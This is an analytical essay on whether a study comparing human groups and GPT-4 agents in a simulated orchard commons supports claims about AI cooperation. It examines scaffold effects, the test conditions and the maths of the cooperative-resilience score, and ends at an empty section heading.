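# Comparing the cooperation and resilience of LLM agents with human baselines: validity and generalisability

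## What is being compared, and how far a claim can reach

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are programs that respond to text with text. With additional software they can act over many steps, for instance by moving through a simulated orchard or bargaining over a price. When several such agents share a setting, they can face a problem long familiar in human groups, where actions that benefit each member can harm the group as a whole. Researchers have therefore begun to compare how well groups of people and groups of AI agents cooperate in the same games. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of people kept a simulated orchard alive through sudden losses of fruit, while groups of GPT-4 agents tended to deplete it.

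Shortening such a result to "GPT-4 cooperates less well than people" leaves out something the experimenters held fixed, and shortening it further to "AI agents are less cooperative than humans" leaves out more.

### The model, the architecture and the environment

To play a game, a language model needs other software to turn the state of the game into a written description, store past events and bring some of them back into the prompt, and convert the model's reply into a move. The software may also prompt the model for a plan. This software is the agent architecture, which engineers also call a scaffold or harness. An LLM agent is the model and the architecture together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

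Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write this as a formula:

π = LLM(f(o))

Here o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffolding function that processes it, and π is the policy, the rule that links observations to actions. Changing f changes the policy even if the model stays the same. The environment, which some papers call the substrate, is the set of rules and dynamics in which the agents interact. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from the co-players because the same rules with different partners make a different test. A scenario is one setting of an environment, with a given set of co-players or a given number of shocks. So "GPT-4 cooperates" is shorthand for "GPT-4 cooperates within a particular architecture and environment, with particular partners."

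The best measurements of how much the architecture matters come from tests of skill. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) changed only the scaffold on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and a single model's accuracy moved by as much as 28 percentage points. At the harder level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a median spread of 15.6 points between scaffolds that run the same model. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold with the same model differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions do not account for the gap.

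Those numbers come from fixing code and do not transfer directly to cooperation, but there are signs that the general point does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds also change measured safety, by amounts that vary between benchmarks. In a setting closer to the orchard, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the shared resource last significantly longer.

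### Two social dilemmas in small numbers

In a social dilemma, each person does best by exploiting partners who cooperate, but if everyone does this, they all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition to organise six decades of experiments on people.

A commons is a shared resource that regrows if its users take little and collapses if they take too much. In a simple example, three harvesters share one tree that holds at most ten apples. Every night the tree grows one new apple for every two still hanging. At the start of a seven-day season, each harvester chooses to take either one or two apples a day for the whole season. If there are too few apples to go round, they split what there is.

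If all three take one, seven apples remain each evening, three grow back overnight, and everyone finishes the season with seven. Now let one of them take two. The tree starts the next three mornings with nine, seven and four apples, and by the fourth evening it is bare for good. The greedy harvester has eight apples and the others have four each. If all three take two, the tree dies on the second day and everyone has four. One harvester's total for the season looks like this:

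| How many of the other two take two a day | Taking one a day brings | Taking two a day brings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 8 |
| One | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 4 |

Whatever the others do, greed brings one apple more. Three harvesters who all follow that reasoning get four apples instead of seven.

The research version, on which the orchard experiment draws, is a computer game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The chance that an empty spot regrows an apple at each time step depends on the number of apples nearby: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A full patch can therefore replace a picked apple, but a patch that loses its last apple never regrows.

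The second dilemma is the public goods game. Four players receive ten tokens each and decide in secret how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, whoever paid in. With endowment e, contribution c, multiplier m and N players, player i earns

e − cᵢ + (m/N) × (sum of all contributions)

With m = 2 and N = 4, a player who contributes one token gets half a token back, and the group's total rises by one token. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four contribute everything, and keeps 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15 each. The dilemma exists whenever m is between 1 and N.

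The two games require different things of a player. In the public goods game, cooperation means giving, and a player can work out the best joint outcome from the rules with one line of arithmetic. In the commons, it means holding back, and a player also has to foresee how today's harvest affects next week's stock. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures in their simulation to an inability to work out such long-term effects. An agent that ruins a commons may therefore be selfish or bad at forecasting, and an observer can't tell which from the collapse alone.

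### Sharing, surviving and recovering

Prosocial behaviour here means action that benefits others or the group at some cost to the actor. This wording is close to that of *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review that counts contributions in public goods games as prosocial. Psychologists have not settled on one definition. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, sort the definitions by whether they stress the actor's intention, the consequences for others, or society's approval. They found a relevant definition in only 70 of 273 articles on the subject in four psychology journals.

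Whether prosocial behaviour is defined by consequences or by intention matters in practice for LLM agents. Suppose an agent leaves the last apple on a tree because the written description of the scene omitted it. Leaving the apple is prosocial if judged by its consequences, but the agent did not intend it. Game scores record consequences, so a claim about an agent's motives needs further evidence, such as how the agent behaves when the description is accurate and it would clearly gain by taking the apple.

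Cooperative resilience is a group's ability to maintain or restore its joint welfare when something disrupts it. It may often be a by-product of prosocial behaviour, but one can occur without the other.

An equality index alone does not show whether a group can sustain its resource. The three greedy harvesters take four apples each, a perfectly equal split, and their tree is dead on the second day. Piatti and colleagues found the same combination in groups running Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 91 out of 100 on equality but never kept a resource going past the first month. GPT-4o, the best model in that 2024 test, scored only slightly higher on equality, at 94, but kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in 53% of runs.

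A resource can also recover without being shared. Suppose a storm leaves four apples on a tree used by three harvesters. If they keep taking one each, the tree is bare by the next day. If they agree to wait two days, the tree grows back to nine apples and can then supply each of them with one a day indefinitely. But one strong harvester could also chase the other two away, wait the same two days, and then eat three apples a day alone. The number of apples on the tree each day is the same whether the three harvesters share or one takes everything.

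Perolat and colleagues saw something like this in their game, where the agents learned by trial and error rather than through a language model. They gave one agent out of twelve a beam that removes a rival from play for 25 time steps. That agent took over a territory, kept the stock inside it healthy and collected more than any of the others typically did, while the rest depleted most of the map. In a separate run where all agents had the beam, the total harvest and its sustainability collapsed, then recovered as the agents fought more, because agents out of play cannot pick apples. A group score that counts only trees and apples would therefore rise as the fighting increased.

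### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. They reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks. Among the articles that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 16% compared results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and about a third included a human baseline, meaning data on how people perform the same task. In the orchard, the phenomenon is cooperative resilience and the task is harvesting under shocks, so poor foresight or a garbled description of the scene could lower the score even if the agents cooperate.

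External validity, or generalisability, is the degree to which a result holds in other environments, with other agents and in other populations. A result can have either kind of validity without the other. A commons score that mostly reflects forecasting skill might be the same across many orchards, but it would still be wrong to call it a measure of cooperation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reliably reproduce its score while missing much of what it should cover. Conversely, an accurate measure of an agent's cooperation in one orchard may not predict how the same agent behaves in a wage dispute.

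### Five claims of increasing reach

The possible readings of a human–AI comparison form a ladder:

1. This agent did worse than these people in this game.
2. This model does worse in this game, whatever architecture surrounds it.
3. LLM agents in general do worse in this game.
4. LLM agents do worse in commons generally.
5. LLM agents are less cooperative than humans.

A claim that compares one agent with one set of people requires enough groups on each side, comparable conditions and an estimate of uncertainty. Members of a group influence one another, so five players in one orchard count as one observation of group behaviour.

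To support a claim about the model itself, experimenters have to run it in several architectures, preferably including some by other designers. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably they rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete model–scaffold systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the figures for models by at most about 0.1. These benchmarks cover tasks such as coding and web use, so the figures may differ for social games, but there too, running more episodes with one architecture doesn't show how the model would behave in another. Claim 2 is easier to refute than to support, because a single architecture in which GPT-4 matches the people in the orchard would refute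 it.

A claim about LLM agents as a class needs evidence from models by several developers and from several generations, each tested in more than one architecture. It also needs a date, because the class changes every few months. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested one model in one architecture and suggest that the weaknesses they saw "may characterize a broader class of LLM agents" that rely on planning, reflection and memory. This is reasonable only as a hypothesis. A quicker way to strengthen it could be to show that a particular component causes the over-harvesting, by removing that component and finding that the trees survive. The finding would then have some force for other agents that share the component.

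To support a claim about commons in general, the test environments have to differ in how the resource regrows, how many players share it and what they can see. Some should be held-out scenarios, which the agents' designers do not see before the test. People must play the same games to provide a human baseline. Even the cover story can affect the results. Piatti and colleagues gave their lake, pasture and river scenarios mathematically equivalent regrowth, but the models still did better at fishing the lake, possibly because the other two stories involve two quantities instead of one.

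The claim that agents are "less cooperative than humans" needs the most evidence. The agents would have to be tested in other dilemmas, such as public goods games and bargaining, with partners who range from generous to exploitative. Pfattheicher and colleagues warn against assuming that findings on one form of prosocial behaviour extend to others. The human sample would also have to be broader. Spadaro and colleagues catalogued 2,636 studies of human cooperation from 78 societies, with 356,283 participants, and a few groups of volunteers at one university cannot represent that range.

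People who deploy agents in groups need different claims for different decisions. Consider a firm whose dozen agents share one computing budget, which is a commons. If the firm buys exactly the system that researchers tested and uses it in much the same setting, the first claim is the relevant one, even if the result depends on a lucky fit between model and architecture, because the firm is buying both. If it puts the same model into its own software, it needs evidence for the second claim. If it has no such evidence, it should run the test itself before letting the agents share a resource that can run out.

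## People and GPT-4 agents in the same simulated orchard

Engineers at Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá ran the orchard experiment. They had already run language-model agents in the same game, Commons Harvest, in 2024. Commons Harvest is part of Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent test environments from Google DeepMind. Melting Pot pairs each environment with a reference set of co-players, so each test fixes the other players as well as the rules.

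### The orchard, the bot and the shocks

Players walk around a grid and score a point for every apple they pick. In the version that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used, six trees hold at most 64 apples in total, or ten to eleven on a full tree. A bare tree never recovers, so the group gains far more if players leave a tree's last apple than if someone picks it, but apples grow back slowly. At the regrowth rates in Perolat and colleagues' original game, a second apple would take about twelve time steps, on average, to appear near a lone apple with nine empty spots around it.

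Every group also shares the orchard with a bot that never stops harvesting and ignores regrowth. Each episode has one, two or three shocks, in which the software deletes each apple in the orchard with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. These combinations make nine scenarios, labelled E1 to E9.

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024), which first defined the group's resilience score, uses the same nine scenarios. In that paper, the software left at least one apple on each tree when it applied a shock. If the later experiment kept that rule, no shock could kill a tree on its own, and a tree died only if someone picked its apples.

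The table gives the share of apples that would survive all the shocks in a scenario if nobody picked any and none grew back.

| | Removal probability 0.3 | Removal probability 0.5 | Removal probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shock | E1: 70% | E2: 50% | E3: 30% |
| Two shocks | E4: 49% | E5: 25% | E6: 9% |
| Three shocks | E7: 34% | E8: 13% | E9: 3% |

The researchers ran the scenarios in order and describe the severity as increasing at each step. By this crude count, it doesn't always increase, since E4 leaves more apples than E3, and E7 leaves more than E3, E5 or E6.

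Each group consisted of either people or GPT-4 agents, and some groups of each kind could send messages. Each episode lasted 250 time steps. The resilience score compares a group's welfare with and without disruption on four indicators: apples left, trees left, equality of the harvest, and satiation, which falls when players go a long time between apples.

### How GPT-4 played

GPT-4 received a written description of the orchard instead of a picture. Software turned the image of each agent's surroundings into a grid of text characters, and then turned the grid into prose. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), which describes the agent's predecessor, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reasoned poorly about positions in a matrix of symbols. The team therefore wrote a generator that gives each object its own sentence, with its coordinates and the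 number of the tree it belongs to.

The rest of the software follows Generative Agents, an architecture that Park and colleagues published in 2023 to make characters in a simulated world behave believably. It adds a memory and a series of prompts to the model. In the 2024 version, a perception module sorted the observations by distance, passed on the ten nearest and stored a record in long-term memory. The model then assessed whether the new information required a change of plan. If it did, a planning module prompted the model for new goals and a new plan. After every 30 observations, or roughly three rounds, a reflection module had the model write three questions about recent events, look up relevant memories and write three insights. Finally, an action module prompted the model to consider opportunities, threats, options and consequences before choosing a move such as "go to this position",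 "explore" or "immobilise that player". Ordinary code worked out the individual steps.

The December 2025 agents kept this general design but used 20 questions in their reflection. They also carried their memories from E1 through E9, so in the last scenario an agent could draw on the eight before it.

Several small choices in the 2024 version could affect how cooperative an agent looks:

- Ten observations cover less than one full tree, once the apples, the empty spots and the other players each take up a sentence.
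- The planning prompt asked how the agent should behave in the long term to maximise its own wellbeing, and the action prompt asked about benefits and harms to the agent itself. Neither asked about the group.
- Every memory received the same importance rating, so importance played no part in deciding which memories came back. The printed formula for recency grows with elapsed time instead of shrinking, which may be a misprint.
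- GPT-3.5 ran most of the modules and GPT-4 only the one that chose actions.

Wherever such details survived into the later agent, they are part of what the comparison with people measured.

Mosquera and colleagues ran their agents ten times in each condition. Oddly, groups told to be cooperative earned less per head than groups told to be selfish, and groups with no assigned personality earned the most. The cooperative agents seldom used the beam that puts another player out of the game for five steps. The models seem to have equated cooperation with not attacking, even where an attack was the only way to stop an over-harvester. Personality made almost no difference to how often an agent headed for the last apple on a tree.

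In another condition, the researchers told every agent in advance that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two then aimed 86% of their attacks at him. The agents could evidently act on a social fact stated in the prompt, but they were less able to infer from a tree's state that it needed sparing. The team concluded that the architecture was inadequate and proposed new modules for understanding the world, communicating, setting common rules and tracking reputations.

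### What the groups did to the trees

People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents throughout, and groups of people who could talk scored highest. Messages helped the agents more than they helped people, but agents with messages still scored lower than people without them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the smaller human gain to people already coordinating well without messages, but the gain would also be smaller if people's scores were already close to the maximum.

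The clearest difference was in how many apples were left. People usually finished an episode with apples still on the trees, and tended not to pick the last ones. The agents picked every apple, generally before the 250 steps were up.

Equality and satiation, however, were similar in the two populations: the agents shared about as evenly as people did and went about as long between apples, even though they destroyed the orchard. This is possible in a short game, because apples left on the trees at the final step earn no points. If the players knew when an episode would end, people gave up points by leaving some of that fruit unpicked. An early collapse would still be a failure, but the similar satiation suggests that the agents' collapse may have come late enough that they lost few apples. None of the four indicators measures the total harvest, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that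 people conserved the resource than that they gained more from it.

The result's reliability depends on how many groups played, which the article's main text doesn't report. The main text also doesn't give the number of participants or repetitions, what the players earned, or which version of GPT-4 the agents used. No journal version had supplied these details by April 2026, when Chacon-Chamorro's own publication list still gave the experiment as a preprint.

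These omissions matter because, if the same few groups played all nine scenarios in sequence, winning all nine is closer to one long observation of each group than to nine separate confirmations. The agent runs are also slow and expensive to repeat. In the 2024 study, an average run in the full orchard cost between $7 and $16 and took between two and nearly four hours. Still, chance alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the gap is large and always in the same direction, and a stripped orchard is an obvious outcome. But the main text doesn't give enough information to put an error bar on the difference.

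The researchers then made the game harder, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. Only people played this version, because the agents had already emptied the easier orchard within 250 steps. Leaving the agents out was a sensible way to save money, but it means the long game shows what people can do and doesn't measure the gap between them and the agents.

People did well in the long game, although the stock of apples fell to 16, about a quarter of capacity, and only about 60% of the six trees survived. Every resilience score was above 0.79 when people could communicate, and scores were also high when they couldn't, except for a visible drop in E7, the scenario with three mild shocks. Communication mainly improved the resilience score and made little difference to the apples, trees, equality or satiation.

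Equality and satiation were slightly lower in the groups that talked. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that this is because these groups kept the bot away from the apples. That explanation only works if the indicators include the bot as a member of the group, in which case a group scores lower for successfully containing the over-harvester.

### Two versions of one game

People and agents faced the same trees, bot and shocks, but they did not play the game in the same way.

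| | People | GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| View of the orchard | Picture | Written description |
| Control | Keyboard | Written choice of action, carried out by software |
| Timing | Real time | Turns |
| Messages | Spoken, up to 10 seconds, in Spanish | Written, up to 50 words, in English |
| Experience of earlier scenarios | Own memory | Stored memories, retrieved into the prompt |

The difference in what the players see probably favours people. Someone looking at a picture can tell at a glance that one tree is nearly bare and another is full, whereas an agent has to work this out from a list of coordinates. The 2024 team chose prose because the models were bad at reading a map. An agent that eats the last apple may not have registered that it was the last, and the experiment can't distinguish this from selfishness or poor foresight.

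Timing gives people and models different advantages. A model in a turn-based game can take as long as it needs to decide, while people had to decide as the bot kept eating. But a person can change direction the moment someone else reaches the tree, whereas an agent in the 2024 design committed to a whole journey and carried it out before the next agent moved. The bot's pace also affects the comparison. In the 2024 design, it made one move for every two by an agent, and a bot that runs on a clock may do more or less damage between two decisions than one that waits for turns.

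Speech lets people talk without taking their hands off the keys. Ten seconds of speech holds perhaps 25 to 30 words, about half the agents' allowance, but a voice also conveys urgency. Nobody knows how much any of these differences contributed to the gap, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Having a few groups of people play in turns from the written descriptions would give a first estimate. If they also stripped the orchard, the interface would be the most likely explanation for the gap.

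Both people and agents played the scenarios in the same order, from E1 to E9, so they always faced the harshest conditions when they had the most practice. The shared order can't have created the gap by itself, but does make it hard to tell how either population responds to severity. In the long game, people's scores rose again in the harsher scenarios, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants were adapting their strategies. That is plausible, and it means a group that played E9 first might score much lower than the published E9 result.

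The comparison in the later scenarios also partly concerns learning. A person who watched a tree die in E2 will probably remember it in E8. An agent will do so only if its software stored the event in a useful form and retrieves it at the right moment. Little can be concluded from a single cell, such as the drop in E7 without communication. By the count of surviving apples, E7 is milder than the scenario just before it, so severity is a poor explanation. Fatigue, one careless group or chance could each explain the drop. Giving different groups the scenarios in different orders would separate the effects of practice from those of severity.

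### Do the messages show two ways of thinking?

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues analysed the messages in two ways, and the results point in different directions.

The first analysis sorted messages into six categories by function. People's and agents' messages looked fairly alike. Both mostly passed on observations about the orchard, people more than agents. People asked more questions, and agents spent more of their messages announcing what they were about to do. Messages that would create a joint commitment, such as an agreement to leave a tree alone, were rare in both groups. So explicit bargaining probably didn't save the orchard when people played. This fits the finding that people did nearly as well without talking.

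The second analysis used an embedding model, which turns each message into a long list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings should get similar lists. The researchers chose a multilingual model because the people spoke Spanish and the agents wrote English, and they projected the results onto a two-dimensional map with t-SNE. The human messages formed a tight cluster and the agents' messages formed a wide cloud, with no overlap. The researchers conclude from this that people and LLMs rely on "fundamentally different semantic structures", which may hinder coordination between them.

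The map can't support that conclusion, because every human message was Spanish speech and every agent message was English writing. A multilingual model is meant to place a sentence close to its translation, but it does so imperfectly, and any remaining trace of the language would separate the two sets completely. The difference between speech and writing would also separate them, because a remark shouted in the middle of a game and a composed message of 50 words differ in length, grammar and completeness, even when both report that a tree is nearly bare. The agents also read the orchard as numbered trees and coordinates, and are likely to write about it in those terms, while someone looking at a screen has no reason to.

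The shapes on the map are also weak evidence. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, and in doing so it distorts larger distances and the relative spread of clusters. A tight human cluster therefore doesn't establish that people used a narrower vocabulary. Counting the distinct words they used would test this more directly.

The researchers could test the claim in simple ways. They could translate the Spanish messages into English, trim both sets to similar lengths and draw the map again, or they could run the GPT-4 agents in Spanish. The most telling control would be a group of English-speaking people who type their messages. If their messages landed apart from those of the Spanish speakers, that separation could not come from a difference between people and machines. The experiment had no mixed groups of people and agents, so it offers no direct evidence on whether they would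 misunderstand each other when trying to coordinate.

### From one agent to "a broader class"

In their conclusions, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one instance, GPT-4 with a Generative Agents architecture. They call its limitations "not necessarily model specific" and suggest that these "may characterize a broader class of LLM agents", namely those that rely on planning, reflection and memory.

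This step moves from the bottom rung of the ladder of claims, that one agent did worse than one set of people in one game, to the third, which concerns LLM agents in general, or at least a large family of them. It skips the second rung, which concerns GPT-4 in other architectures. The claim is carefully worded as a conjecture, with "not necessarily" and "may". The abstract's description of a benchmark "across agent architectures" is less cautious, since the experiment includes only one. The method could be used to compare many architectures, but nobody had yet done so.

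The group's earlier work makes the conjecture harder to accept as it stands. In 2024, before the comparison with people, the group had already found that this kind of agent played the game poorly, and had attributed much of the weakness to the architecture. If that is right, a better architecture around the same model should narrow the gap, and the result would apply to one agent design rather than to LLM agents in general. One finding from 2024 does suggest a more general weakness. The agents' approach to the last apple hardly changed with the personality in the prompt, so the problem isn't just one of tone. But all those personalities ran inside the same software, so the architecture could still be the cause.

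The type of disruption also matters. In the 2024 resilience paper, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared the LLM agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error over more than a million steps). The trained agents generally did better when apples vanished, but the LLM agents did better in all three tests in which two greedy bots invaded temporarily. The LLM agents seemed to adjust their harvesting after the bots left, while the trained agents carried on as before. People were not part of this comparison and might have beaten both. Because the ranking reversed with the type of disruption within one game, it is a poor basis for predicting what happens in a different game.

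The result also does not extend to other kinds of artificial agents. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used small orchards and no language models. They ranked recorded games by resilience, used the ranking to infer a reward that favours resilient play, and trained agents on a mixture of this reward and the usual one for eating apples. In one comparison, these agents took the last apple in 6 of 50 runs, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained only on the apple reward. Over-harvesting can therefore depend heavily on what an agent has learned to pursue. The December 2025 article had suggested that human play could guide the design of better agents, but this follow-up used games played by artificial agents and left human examples to future work.

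Some evidence does favour the broader reading. In preliminary runs of CoMSES's *MASTOC-LLM*, a simulated shared pasture, newer models from three developers produced recurring patterns of collapse, so collapse is not limited to GPT-4. The timing of the collapses depended partly on the length of the agents' memory, which is a feature of the architecture.

The researchers could test whether planning, reflection or memory is responsible by running GPT-4 in the orchard with reflection switched off, or with a planning prompt that mentions the group's welfare as well as the agent's own. At the average prices of the 2024 study, ten runs of one variant would cost about a hundred dollars.

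## How the resilience score is calculated and what it rewards

People ranked above GPT-4 agents in the orchard because they had higher scores for cooperative resilience. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues introduced the score in 2024, with a definition of cooperative resilience that draws on ecology, engineering, psychology and economics. They call a group of people, machines or both resilient if it can anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its joint welfare, and transform in response to them, which includes learning from one shock how to handle the next. A score of 1 means the group did as well as a reference without shocks. Lower scores mean it did worse, and scores above 1 are possible.

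### From two curves to one number

The researchers choose several indicators of a group's welfare and measure each one at every time step. They chose four in 2024 and used essentially the same four in the later comparison with people. For each indicator, they draw a performance curve from episodes with shocks and a reference curve from episodes without shocks. The reference curve shows the group's normal behaviour, which may be far from ideal.

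Three moments divide an episode: the shock (tᵢ), the low point that follows it (t_f) and the end of the recovery period (t_r), typically the last step. The failure profile F is the area under the performance curve between the shock and the low point, divided by the area under the reference curve over the same steps:

F = ∫P(t)dt ÷ ∫R(t)dt, from tᵢ to t_f

If the indicator is apples, F = 0.6 means that the orchard held 60% as many apples during the decline as it would have held without the shock. The recovery profile G is the same ratio from the low point to the end. With Δt_f for the length of the decline and Δt_r for the length of the recovery, the score for one indicator and one shock is

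J = (tᵢ + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) ÷ (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

The score is an average over the whole period. Each step before the shock counts as 1, whatever the group was doing at the time. Each step of the decline counts as F, and each step of the recovery counts as G.

Those early steps can dominate the result. Suppose F is 0.6 and G is 0.2 in an episode of 250 steps. The table compares a shock at step 50, whose low point is at step 100, with a shock at step 200, whose low point is at step 210.

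| | Shock at step 50 | Shock at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 50 × 1 = 50 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Decline | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Recovery | 150 × 0.2 = 30 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 |
| Score (total ÷ 250) | 0.44 | 0.856 |
| Score without the steps before the shock | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The later shock nearly doubles the score, although the group is no better at resisting or recovering. If every apple vanished at step 200 and none came back, J for apples would still be 0.8.

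Scores are therefore comparable only between groups that faced shocks at the same steps. In the 2024 experiment, shocks came at steps 50, 250 and 400, which can't fit into the later experiment's 250-step episodes. The main text of the 2025 article gives no new schedule. If people and GPT-4 agents faced the same schedule, timing doesn't explain the gap between their scores, but readers still can't tell whether a score of 0.79 reflects a good recovery or a late shock.

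The formula comes from engineering, where the credit for early steps makes more sense. *Practical Resilience Metrics for Coastal Infrastructure Features* (Ayyub, 2019) sets it out for structures such as levees and floodwalls. For these structures, the time of the incident is random, and the time to failure depends on the structure's strength relative to the load on it. A floodwall that stands for forty years before a storm damages it therefore deserves credit for those years, whereas in the orchard the experimenter chooses the step at which the incident happens.

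One alternative is to leave out the early steps. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, a 2026 engineering study, includes a measure that covers only the time from the start of the disruption to full restoration. But Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, a review of 273 publications, warn that starting the measurement when performance drops can undervalue the ability to resist or predict a disruption. It would be better to divide performance by the reference in the early steps, as in all the others. As the formula stands, a group that strips half the orchard before the first shock gets a full score for that period, which can only have helped the GPT-4 agents.

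In 2025, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also printed a different version of the formula. It defines each profile as the integral of performance divided by baseline at each moment, then multiplies it by the length of the phase as before. Read literally, this counts the duration twice. A group unaffected by the shock at step 50 would have profiles of 50 and 150 instead of 1 and 1, and would score (50 + 50² + 150²) ÷ 250, or about 100. Since the article defines 1 as a match with the baseline, the researchers must have used a normalised form. Their 2026 article on incentives repeats the misprint, but its reported scores are again on the normal scale. The 2024 version, which agrees with Ayyub's, is the better starting point for recomputing the score.

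### Combining shocks and indicators

When an episode has more than one shock, the 2024 method gives each its own J and then combines successive scores:

combined score = (J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁)

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. A group that scores 0.6 after one shock and 0.8 after the next gets 0.84, while a group with the same scores in the opposite order gets 0.56. This is meant to reward groups that learn.

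The rule has the odd side effect that a somewhat worse response to the first shock raises the total, as long as the first score is above 0.5. A group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.8, but a group that scores 0.5 and then 0.8 gets 0.845.

In 2024, agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher with three mild shocks than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the score's reward for improvement, and suggest that the system may have become more tolerant of disruption. But these agents used a simple feedforward network, which keeps no memory of earlier steps, so they can't have learned from the earlier shocks unless their training continued during the test.

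A later shock can also score higher simply because more steps came before it. Suppose that tᵢ counts from the start of the episode and that each recovery period ends at the next shock. A group that always has half its normal apples after a shock then scores 0.60 for a shock at step 50 and 0.81 for one at step 250. The rule counts this increase as improvement and returns 0.86, which is higher than either score.

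The researchers write that they adopted the 2024 method, but the formulas in their 2025 article have only one shock time and no rule for improvement. Readers therefore can't tell how they combined the shocks in six of the nine scenarios.

The last step combines the indicators into one score using the harmonic mean, which is the number of indicators divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The harmonic mean gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, three indicators at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.3. This is sensible for measuring joint welfare, because a high score for sharing the harvest equally shouldn't hide the death of the orchard.

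But two of the four indicators, apples and trees, measure nearly the same thing. A group with 0.9 for both equality and satiation and 0.3 for both apples and trees scores 0.45. If apples and trees were combined into one indicator, the group would score 0.54. The GPT-4 agents had this kind of profile, sharing about as evenly as people but leaving far less fruit. Their lower score therefore mostly repeats information about how much fruit they left. In 2026 the team replaced trees with each agent's total consumption, so scores from the two articles are not on the same scale.

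### One baseline for four groups

In 2024 the researchers compared each group with its own undisturbed behaviour. This can overstate the resilience of a group that always does badly, because disruption can't make its performance much worse. Poulin and Kane cite the example of road traffic in Los Angeles, which has worse everyday delays than Jacksonville but copes better with disruption. Which city's roads count as more resilient depends on whether each city is compared with its own normal traffic or with a common standard.

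To compare people with GPT-4 agents, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues switched to a common baseline. For each indicator, they averaged five episodes from each of the four groups (people and agents, with and without messages) and took the median of each average curve over time. The baseline is a single number, the median of those four medians.

In an invented example, the median number of apples is 44 for people who talk, 40 for people who don't, 20 for agents with messages and 12 for agents without. The baseline is the median of these four numbers, which is 30, halfway between the middle two. People who keep 36 apples after a shock are at 1.2 times the baseline. If the researchers add a better agent with a median of 42, the baseline rises to 40, and the same people are at 0.9 times the baseline with the same number of apples. Dropping the weakest group of agents instead would have the same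 effect. Poulin and Kane point out that a change in the reference can matter as much as a change in performance.

People would probably still outscore these GPT-4 agents under any common baseline, because people left more apples and trees and did about as well on the other two indicators. For groups with different strengths, a new baseline can reverse the order because it changes how much each indicator lowers the harmonic mean. A team that tests a new agent therefore needs the original curves, or at least the original baseline values, to compare the agent's score with the published ones.

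The switch also weakens the main argument for having a resilience score. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that totals and averages are static summaries, which miss how a group declines and recovers. That is a good reason to look at the whole curve. But when the baseline is a single number, F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r equals the sum of the indicator over all the steps after the shock, divided by the baseline, so the low point no longer has a separate role in the calculation.

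With a single shock, the score for each indicator is an average over time, with the steps before the shock given full marks. The order of high and low values after the shock therefore doesn't affect the score. For example, if the baseline is 30 apples and the shock comes at step 50, one orchard might hold 10 apples for the next 100 steps and 40 for the last 100, while another holds 40 and then 10. Both score 0.87 for apples, although the first has recovered and the second is collapsing.

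This makes one result from the long game harder to interpret. Communication raised people's resilience scores but hardly changed the averages of the four indicators, which the researchers take as a sign that the score captures something the averages miss. They may be right, because those averages pool nine scenarios. But the harmonic mean could also have produced the difference, as could the rule for improvement, if the team applied it. Publishing the curves for each scenario would settle the question.

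### A ranking that reversed in one orchard

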